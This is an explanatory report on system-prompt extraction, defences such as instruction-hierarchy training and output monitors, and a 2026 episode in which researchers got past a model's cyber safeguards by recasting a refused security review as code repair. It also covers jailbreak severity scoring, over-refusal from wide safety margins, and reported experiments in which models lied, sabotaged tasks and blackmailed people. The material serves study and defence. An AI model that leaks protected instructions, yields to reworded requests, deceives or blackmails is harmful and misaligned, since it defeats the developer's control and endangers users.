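Zoppi Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem of verification by planting their own secret. In a study published in November 2026, they gave each model a system prompt containing a random code of 16 letters and digits and an order never to reveal it in any form, including translation. Since there are about 5 × 10^28 such codes, a model can't produce the right one by luck. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to obtain the code from 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

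It succeeded with 296 of them, or 86% of the models that could be tested; another 17 were unusable for the test. In more than half of the successful cases, including four with models released later, the request that worked involved a language other than English. The order explicitly forbade translation, so the models failed to follow it, rather than exploiting a gap the developer had left.

Most of the 50 models that did not reveal the secret code are recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About half of the 50 are OpenAI's. In the last stage of the work, about 2,700 conversations produced only one more success. GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all did.

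A success means a model followed a user's request over an explicit order at least once. The order didn't explain what the code was for, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. The models also had no external safeguards. Since a success required the exact code to appear in a reply, a few lines of software could have blocked every success, although an attacker would then have asked for the code in a disguised form.

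*Just Ask*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, recovered full or nearly full prompts from almost all of the 41 commercial models it tested. It first appeared in January 2026, before the release of many of the models that later kept the planted code secret. A vendor's own prompt may also lack an instruction to keep it secret, so the two results don't contradict each other.

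### Instructions, filters and detectors

Developers usually try to protect a system prompt by adding an instruction not to reveal it, which is free and hardly affects normal answers. Yang and colleagues tested this and other defences with 50 realistic system prompts, 200 extraction requests for each model and about 5,000 harmless questions. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt it revealed, and also scored the quality of the answers to the harmless questions. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across the three open models.

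| Defence | Prompt revealed (lower is better) | Quality of normal answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to disclose | 4.7–6.1 | 6.6–7.6 |
| Output detection | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| Prompt replaced with learned numbers | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 |
| Instruction strengthened with learned numbers | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 |

Output detection checks a reply before the user sees it. The simplest version compares the reply with the system prompt and blocks long matches, which stops a plain copy but misses a translation or a paraphrase. PromptKeeper, the version in the table, instead uses a statistical test of whether the model would have been likely to write the same reply without the real prompt. In realistic applications, harmless answers vary so much that the test often mistakes them for leaks, and the quality of the answers falls.

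The third method replaces the written prompt with a set of numbers trained to influence the model in roughly the same way, so there is no text for the model to repeat. However, the numbers reproduce a complicated prompt imperfectly, so the application follows its own rules less well.

Yang and colleagues' method, AREA, keeps the written prompt and adds a few trained numbers after the instruction not to disclose it. The training raises the model's attention to that instruction, teaches it a fixed refusal and penalises changes to ordinary answers. Its success gives some support to their theory about attention, though the refusal training may explain part of the effect. The method takes about nine minutes of computing per prompt, and only someone who runs the model can use it, which excludes most businesses that rent one. It was less effective when the researchers simulated a very strong attacker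 by repeatedly revising their requests and selecting them by comparison with the true prompt. The replies then closely resembled the prompt in meaning, though mostly as paraphrases.

Query detection instead looks for suspicious questions. Some extraction attempts are obvious, but others are spread over several questions that each look harmless. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector that first checks each question alone and then compares it with earlier ones in the conversation. People trying to extract a prompt often ask for the same thing in slightly different words, and the detector looks for the resulting pattern of similarities. It does not use the system prompt or the replies.

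In mixed traffic, it caught 91% to 100% of extraction queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. When the researchers used it against two automated attacks, the attacks extracted exact copies of the prompt in at most 1% of cases and recognizable pieces in at most 9%.

Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one question in a thousand were an extraction attempt, a detector that wrongly flagged 3.4% of the rest would stop about 34 harmless questions for each attack. The detector would also miss an attacker who spread the attempt over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues say that a reduction in measured leakage doesn't prove that a prompt is confidential.

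### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

The remaining defence is to change the model itself through instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches it to rank instructions by source so that developer text outranks user text when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes such a ranking, but a model follows it only as well as its training allows.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking mathematically. Start with the set of all possible replies, B₀. Then take the sources in order of authority and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that source i's instructions allow:

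Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model obeys each source of instructions as far as more authoritative sources permit, so the hierarchy protects a secret only if someone with authority has asked for secrecy. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the model to keep its instructions confidential, and a visitor asks for a French translation of them. No reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the visitor's request. If the shop's only instruction is to write politely, the model can follow both instructions and should provide a polite translation.

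Wallace and colleagues first applied this training in 2024, to GPT-3.5. The model learned to answer as if a low-priority instruction were absent when it conflicted with a higher-priority one. The Decoder reported that resistance to attacks such as prompt extraction rose by up to 63%, and that the model began to refuse some harmless requests.

A model trained to keep secrets can learn to refuse too much, because a model that refuses whenever a password comes up will never reveal one. IH-Challenge, OpenAI's training set from March 2026, addresses this with simple tasks that a short program can grade. Some tell the model to hide its system prompt or a PIN, and others tell it to avoid certain words. An attacking model without safety training writes a user message for each task, tests it on the model in training and revises it. Other tasks only appear to involve a secret. For example, the system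 prompt may contain a password and state that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to share it.

Guo and colleagues used these tasks to retrain GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and then paid 127 people to attack it. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked and shared a bounty if they succeeded.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Attempts that succeeded |
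|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After retraining | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After retraining, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People tried harder against the retrained model but broke about a third as many tasks. The output monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each reply against the hierarchy, helped further. Hiding the system prompt was only one of the 19 types of task, so these figures don't give a rate for prompt extraction. The tasks also resembled those used in training. On Tensor Trust, an outside test that includes protecting a password, when the secret was in the developer's instructions, the retrained model resisted users 91% of the time, up from 76%.

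Retraining made the model slightly worse on ordinary questions, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. Leaving out the tasks with false secrets made the model slightly more robust but much less helpful on sensitive questions, where its score fell from 0.77 to 0.61. When the team used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

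Researchers elsewhere have had similar results. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training models to work out how a request relates to higher-ranking instructions before answering. This training improved the models' results by about 20 percentage points when instructions conflicted.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents this ranking as a general safety measure, since a forbidden request and an attempt to get private information both require a model to follow a less trusted source over a more trusted one. Training models to follow the ranking may explain why so many OpenAI models kept the planted code secret, although Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not test the cause. Such training has made hidden instructions much easier to protect than they were in 2023. But a business that needs certainty can't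 rely on a model that still breaks a rule once in several hundred tries.

### Trade secret or public document

Many businesses want to keep their prompts secret because the prompt is a large part of their product. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the feature ran on instructions written with teachers and other education specialists. Willison tried several ways of asking for the instructions and got the same fairly short text each time. A competitor could give that text to another model and have a similar tutor within minutes. OpenAI can tolerate such copying because it also owns the model, but someone who sells a chatbot through the GPT Store may own nothing except the prompt.

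Businesses also worry that a leak helps attackers, who can look for gaps in any safety rules the prompt may include. About 0.8% of the leaks that Yang and colleagues found, mostly on one platform, included the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks. They also cite a flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant, that let an attacker use leaked instructions to misuse a tool for opening web addresses and steal files containing sensitive settings.

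OWASP says developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. In the Windsurf case, the tool lacked proper protection, and hiding the prompt would not have fixed that. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit. Customers can learn the limit without harm if the bank's own software refuses transfers that exceed it. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, the bank has a serious problem even if nobody has read the prompt.

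OWASP therefore advises developers to keep passwords, keys and lists of permissions out of the prompt and to enforce important rules in ordinary software. It warns that training a model to protect its prompt does not guarantee that the prompt will stay secret. This is sound security advice, and following it would have greatly limited the damage from the 17 or so applications that exposed credentials. But it does not help a developer whose only worry is that someone will copy the wording. Some safety rules also cannot move into software. For example, the model itself has to be given a rule about how to talk to a distressed user.

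Anthropic goes further than OWASP and does not treat disclosure as a security risk at all. It publishes the prompts for its Claude chat apps, in an archive that Willison traces back to July 2024. Publishing them probably does little harm to Anthropic's business, since its main product is the model. But the disclosure is incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic released two new features of the Claude apps with almost no documentation, and Willison had to experiment to learn how they worked.

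Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review a company's prompt in confidence before launch and publish only whether it passed. This would keep the wording from competitors and still give users some assurance. But companies can change a prompt in minutes, so auditors would need a way to check that the approved version is the one in use.

### What outsiders have learned from prompts

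The case for openness rests partly on what people have found in prompts that became public. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts, so Willison could search them for a cause. He suspected an instruction that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI later blamed different instructions, including one that described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, but that wording did not appear in the published prompt history.

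Outsiders could therefore compare the published prompts with xAI's explanation, and the comparison showed that the published record was incomplete. Willison suggested that xAI publish every new prompt automatically. The software developer Ian Bicking thought the main fault was not in the prompt, because a small change of instructions doesn't have this effect on other companies' models. If he is right, Grok's safety training was more at fault than its prompt.

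The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model had been looking for its maker's views, and added a sentence to the prompt telling it to rely on independent analysis instead. Because xAI published the change, anyone could see that the fix was a prompt edit, which is quick to make but leaves the model's underlying tendency in place.

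Lin and colleagues searched the 88 prompts for instructions that might protect users or work against them. A Claude model marked possible examples, six trained people screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed. They found 2,346 protective instructions and 74 problematic ones, and 34 of the 88 products (39%) had at least one problematic instruction. One was never to admit to being an AI. Another was to use information about the user in answers without saying so.

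Companies have an obvious reason to hide instructions like these from users, who have good reason to want to know about them. Ordinary safety training would not reveal the instructions either, because the model is doing what its developer asked.

The 39% is a rough figure because products with easily extracted prompts are probably overrepresented and some texts may be out of date. Anthropic's products did best, with an average of 62.3 protective entries and 0.1 problematic ones. Anthropic's own model made the first selection, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, although people checked the results.

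### When a leak is a failure of training

When Claude shows a user its chat prompt, no safeguard has failed, because Anthropic never tried to prevent it. The same is true of the roughly 500 leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' study that had no instruction against disclosure. Their developers may have wanted secrecy, but without any sign of this in its input, the model had no reason under the hierarchy to refuse. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise treats unauthorised extraction as a failure when it conflicts with higher-priority instructions.

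Bing's chatbot broke a rule when it revealed its instructions, since Microsoft had told it to keep them confidential. But Wallace and colleagues only published their method for teaching models to rank instructions in 2024, so in early 2023 Microsoft was probably relying on a skill that nobody had deliberately taught the model. The leak is therefore better evidence that training was missing than that it failed. Many of the 296 models that revealed the planted code, particularly the small and specialised ones, may also never have been trained to prioritise a system prompt over a user's requests.

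A leak is entirely a training failure when the developer has trained the model to protect the leaked text and also told it to. The retrained GPT-5-Mini meets both conditions, and people still broke 11.7% of its tasks. A leaked access key is not entirely a training failure, because the developer should never have put the key where a model could repeat it.

A model's success at keeping secrets is also weak evidence that its other restrictions will hold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the few models that never revealed the planted code, yet FAR.AI had found many universal jailbreaks for it a few months earlier.

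## When a bypass is serious: the recall of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after hearing that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all its customers. The people who have described the researchers' test broadly agree on what the model did, but disagree about whether it was dangerous or even counted as a bypass.

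### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government did not object.

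On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

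Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in exploringchatgpt's *Alexa, Cancel the Future*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix or withdraw the model. These accounts could all be true, but they leave open how much Anthropic knew about the government's concern when it refused.

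At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

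Lutnick based the order on a power to control emerging technologies and another to stop products from reaching foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department's published opinions had also held that using software remotely was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) requests the technical evaluations behind the decision and asks whether other public models had the same capability.

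On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, but Fable stayed offline. He wrote in his letter that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after what he described as an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Anthropic also agreed to notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Fable, which had been on sale for less than four days before it was withdrawn, returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

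### What Amazon's researchers found

The most detailed outside account of the test comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic had privately given her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

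The change of framing worked because finding and fixing a flaw require much the same knowledge. A model has to locate a flaw before it can repair it, and anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaw was. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’*, published in Fortune, that attackers could therefore use the same process. Anthropic also acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work backwards from a security patch to an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

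Fable refused the direct request but complied when it was reworded. Anthropic says it set its safeguards to block borderline work of this kind, so the usual definition of a jailbreak seems to apply. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass at all. She argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that any attempt to stop the model from helping them would only make it worse at defence. Her objection is more convincing as a claim about harm, since a safeguard can fail without giving the user anything dangerous.

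Anthropic made that claim too, and tested it. It reports that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, which Kahn reports was organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. The letter is weaker evidence than Anthropic's comparison, because Moussouris was apparently the only signatory who had read Amazon's paper. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had the most to gain from it.

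The government's case depends more on the model behind the safeguards than on what this technique extracted. Mythos could find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without human help. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, a gap in Fable's safeguards is more worrying than GPT-5.5 giving the same answer, because a better technique might reach abilities that GPT-5.5 doesn't have. This is a sensible reason to investigate quickly, but a weaker reason for a recall, because nobody had demonstrated such a bypass. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* did not produce one that summer either.

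Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. If so, a serious attacker was interested in the technique, but may have gained nothing from Fable that it couldn't have got from Kimi.

A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision, according to CyberScoop. The Pentagon had earlier named the company a supply-chain risk after a public dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

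### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence relies on the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. In early July the company published a list of how the classifiers should handle four kinds of cybersecurity request. "Dual use" means that attackers and defenders want the same help.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
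| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; blocks are mostly false positives |

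The margin exists because a classifier has to judge a request before anyone knows how the answer will be used, and it can't place the boundary exactly. If five of every 1,000 requests in the margin come from people who would use the answer to do harm, blocking all 1,000 stops those five but also turns away 995 harmless requests. A developer might accept that tradeoff for a model with exceptional hacking skills, and Anthropic made Fable's margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

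After a bypass, investigators can judge its seriousness from the answer itself. If the answer contains only help that a weaker model gives freely, the attacker has gained little, even though the classifier failed. A breach of the core prohibition is more serious because the material it covers, such as working ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. A technique that reaches only the margin around the core prohibition also shows Anthropic where its classifier is weak before anyone reaches the prohibited material.

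Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the low-risk category. The exploit demonstration is harder to place there, since Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic would presumably answer that every model it tested could do the same, but its list makes an exception on those grounds only for finding flaws, not for exploiting them. Anthropic also published the list after the recall, when it already knew how it wanted this case to be classified.

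A wide margin creates more rules to break, so a cautious developer will receive more reports of jailbreaks than a permissive one. GPT-5.5 found similar flaws without any bypass, so there was no jailbreak to report to the White House. If governments treated every breach as grounds for a recall, a company could protect itself by forbidding less. But if they accepted every company's word that a breach was only in the margin, companies could explain away serious failures. Both problems arise because there is no agreed measure of how much a breach helps the attacker.

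### The new classifier

Before Fable returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

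The 99% figure covers one technique that the developer already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier will block a new one. An attacker who kept trying might occasionally succeed even with the known technique.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a number, so it's hard to judge whether the block was worthwhile. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which leaves honest programmers to continue with a weaker model. Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws, so an attacker who wanted only those flaws might lose very little. The block makes more sense as protection against a future version of the technique that could use Fable's unusual abilities.

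Moussouris had predicted this drawback in June. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. She also expects other American companies to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid export controls of their own. Resilient Cyber's newsletter essay *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives a small example. The classifier switched the writer's conversation from Fable to Opus 4.8 during a search for research on jailbreaks.

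### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard rating for software flaws. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

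| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | Output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

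Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could require great skill at prompting and still give a competent hacker nothing new. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs hacking expertise to pick the few working answers out of many wrong ones.

Assessors score capability gain before anything else:

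initial level = 0, if capability gain is 0;

otherwise, the level assigned to (gain + breadth + ease + discoverability).

A gain of zero therefore ends the scoring, however famous or easy the technique is. In all other cases the result is a minimum, which assessors can raise, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the draft's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

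Anthropic illustrates the importance of timing with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have had a way into systems around the world that their owners didn't know about. A technique that worked only on this flaw would have scored 0 for breadth, which would have lowered the total. But the draft allows assessors to raise the level when a narrow technique exposes a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

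Now suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. Every scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is 0, scoring stops, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

Amazon's technique would also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. If government assessors found even a small gain over those models, perhaps because Fable was faster or more reliable, the other three axes would count. The technique worked on more than one flaw and was very easy to find after the press coverage, so its score could rise well above the minimum. Under the scale, the dispute of June 2026 therefore depends on how much better Fable's help was than what other models already gave, which outside testers could measure.

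One drawback of measuring severity against other tools is that the weakest safeguards in the industry can set the baseline. If a rival released a model with the same hacking capabilities and poor safeguards, a serious jailbreak of Fable could drop to informational on the scale, even though people could do more damage with AI than before. A government may care more about the total danger than about how much one bypass adds to it, which is what the scale measures.

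0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scheme from a programme that pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities, treats other models in nearly the opposite way to Anthropic's. It scores each technique out of 10 and gives more points to those that work on more models. Up to 2.5 points depend on the share of tested companies whose models are affected, and up to 1.5 on the share of models. The rest depend on how many subjects the technique covers and how dangerous the output is. The score doesn't count how much the technique helps attackers beyond what existing tools offer. It is therefore suited to deciding which technique threatens the most products, while Anthropic's is better for judging whether one product has made attackers more capable.

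### Who keeps the score

Anthropic helped write a scale that would be used to grade its own failures, just after arguing in public that one of those failures was minor because it involved no capability gain. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability ratings and recommends that an independent body take over. It favours OWASP, which is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The essay's author and representatives of Anthropic are founding members of that project, so the people behind this alternative also have interests, though more varied ones.

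The rule that assessors can't lower a score offers some protection, but only after they assign the four numbers. A developer that wanted a low rating could judge the capability gain to be zero, and the rule would never apply. Outside researchers already complain about this kind of discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies listen to their findings but dispute how severe they are, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, helped draft the scale, which is a partial check, but Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic.

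While Fable was still offline, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and match its response to that severity (CNAS, 2026). This would take the decision away from the companies. It would work better than the improvised response of June only if officials also published their criteria, as the four members of Congress had asked.

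The draft jailbreak scale seems to share another weakness with CVSS, the system for scoring software flaws. CVSS scores measure how bad a flaw could be in general, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or what it would expose in a particular organisation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using them to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, according to Resilient Cyber. The jailbreak scale leaves out much the same information. It would give a single score to a technique that might make a customer-service bot write something embarrassing but make an agent with access to a company's servers shut them down.

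In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to those in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to define its own failures as minor, but the companies would still be setting the criteria for rating jailbreaks of their own models.

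## Whether a bypass shows a fault in alignment

A severity score rates how much an attacker gained from a bypass. Researchers who worry about more capable AI care more about what the bypass implies about the model. They call a model aligned when it behaves as people intended, and since ChatGPT's release they have disagreed about whether a jailbreak shows that a model is misaligned.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. A jailbreak might show that the developer can't reliably control the product. It might show that the model has no stable values, only habits that rewording a request can undo. Some people also conclude that the model would act badly even when nobody is trying to make it, for example by deceiving its users.

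The claim about control is easy to support. If a developer forbids ransomware and a user gets ransomware, control has failed at least once, and AISI's universal jailbreaks show that it can fail across a whole category. Unprovoked bad conduct is a separate matter. Suppose a share a of conversations are attacks, and the model acts badly in a share f of those and a share g of all the others. Its overall rate of bad conduct is

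a × f + (1 − a) × g.

A jailbreak test measures how often a model acts badly when attacked, but not how often it does so in ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and half of the attacks succeed, successful attacks make up 0.005% of all conversations. If the model also acted badly in 1% of ordinary conversations, those failures would be about 200 times as common as successful attacks, but the test result would be the same as if there were none.

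Evidence about g has to come from other experiments. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes simulations in which models lied, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people. In many of these, researchers gave the model a goal and then added conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. Such experiments come closer to testing unprovoked conduct than jailbreaks do, though the staged conditions also put pressure on the model.

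### Alexander's warning

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that its jailbreaks were a warning about stronger systems. He cared less about whether a chatbot said offensive things than about OpenAI having tried very hard to prevent it and failed. People involved in the work had also told him that they had no better method ready for future systems.

Alexander doubted that more of the same training would be enough. When Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, it needed about 6,000 examples of the model's mistakes to halve the failure rate. If every further 6,000 examples halved it again, about 80,000 would cut the rate 10,000-fold, and OpenAI could easily afford that many. But Alexander worried that the gains might level off before the rate got near zero.

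Alexander still expected OpenAI to solve its immediate problem, to the point where only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives could break its models. That forecast fits AISI's later results fairly well, since its experts now need hours for what once took minutes. He thought this level of security would be enough for chatbots but not for an AI whose first serious failure would be a disaster. He inferred a lack of control from jailbreaks. He also feared an AI that behaved well only while people were watching, but he argued for that separately and thought ChatGPT was incapable of it.

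Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, had a different worry that month. If companies presented inoffensive chatbots as the great success of alignment, people who found those chatbots annoying might turn against alignment research. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, agreed but objected to treating work on present failures as unrelated to work on catastrophic ones. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, has since restated Alexander's case in stronger terms. It treats jailbreaks as evidence that a model's friendly persona is superficial.

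The argument is weakest when it moves from chatbots to stronger systems, because it assumes that developers will keep relying on the same kind of training. They have since added classifiers and monitoring, which improve control of a product without necessarily improving the model. But the record since 2022 supports Alexander's narrower point that a company can work for years to eliminate a behaviour and still fail.

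### Ordinary use and attack

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model that is harmless in ordinary use from one that stays harmless when an adversary constructs the worst possible input, and calls the second property adversarial alignment. Slightly altered pictures can fool an image classifier that sorts ordinary photographs very well. On this view, a jailbreak exposes the same general weakness of neural networks and is little evidence of how the model behaves with people who aren't attacking it.

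Carlini and colleagues also showed how hard it is to establish whether a model is adversarially aligned. Existing automated attacks mostly failed against Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, but this could have meant either that the model was robust or that the attacks were poor. The researchers therefore used brute force to find inputs that made an older model produce a particular rare word, then gave the attacks the same task. The better attack solved only 11% of these tests, or 31% when it could change ten times as much text, so its failures against Vicuna were weak evidence that the model was robust. The researchers had much more success using altered pictures against open models that accept images, and they conjectured that better text attacks would follow. Such attacks were later developed, including the optimized nonsense text that Qi and colleagues tested in 2024.

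Carlini and colleagues did not mean the distinction to be reassuring. They noted that if a future system could cause a catastrophe, one successful attack would be devastating however well the system behaved the rest of the time.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar make the more reassuring argument in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. In late 2022 Meta withdrew its model Galactica within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT, released a couple of weeks later, became a mass-market product, largely because its training stopped it from abusing users who hadn't asked for abuse. Narayanan and colleagues consider this the main success of alignment. They consider its failures against skilled adversaries irrelevant, because those adversaries can use an open model with its safety training removed.

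That argument is weaker when a commercial model can do things that open models can't, which was the US government's worry about Fable 5. Narayanan and colleagues also saw a limit to the argument. They compared a chatbot's failures to lapses in social media moderation, where a single mistake usually does little damage, but they thought software security was the better comparison for an assistant that can read a user's email.

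The line between ordinary use and attack isn't always sharp either. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that reasoning models, after further training on harmless reasoning problems, could reason their way into complying with harmful requests that nobody had disguised. The training made the models more compliant in general, and their reasoning then made the requests seem less harmful to them. A small amount of training in safety reasoning largely fixed this. The failure occurred in ordinary use, but it isn't an example of unprovoked bad conduct because the user had still asked for something harmful.

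### A rule the model may never have learned

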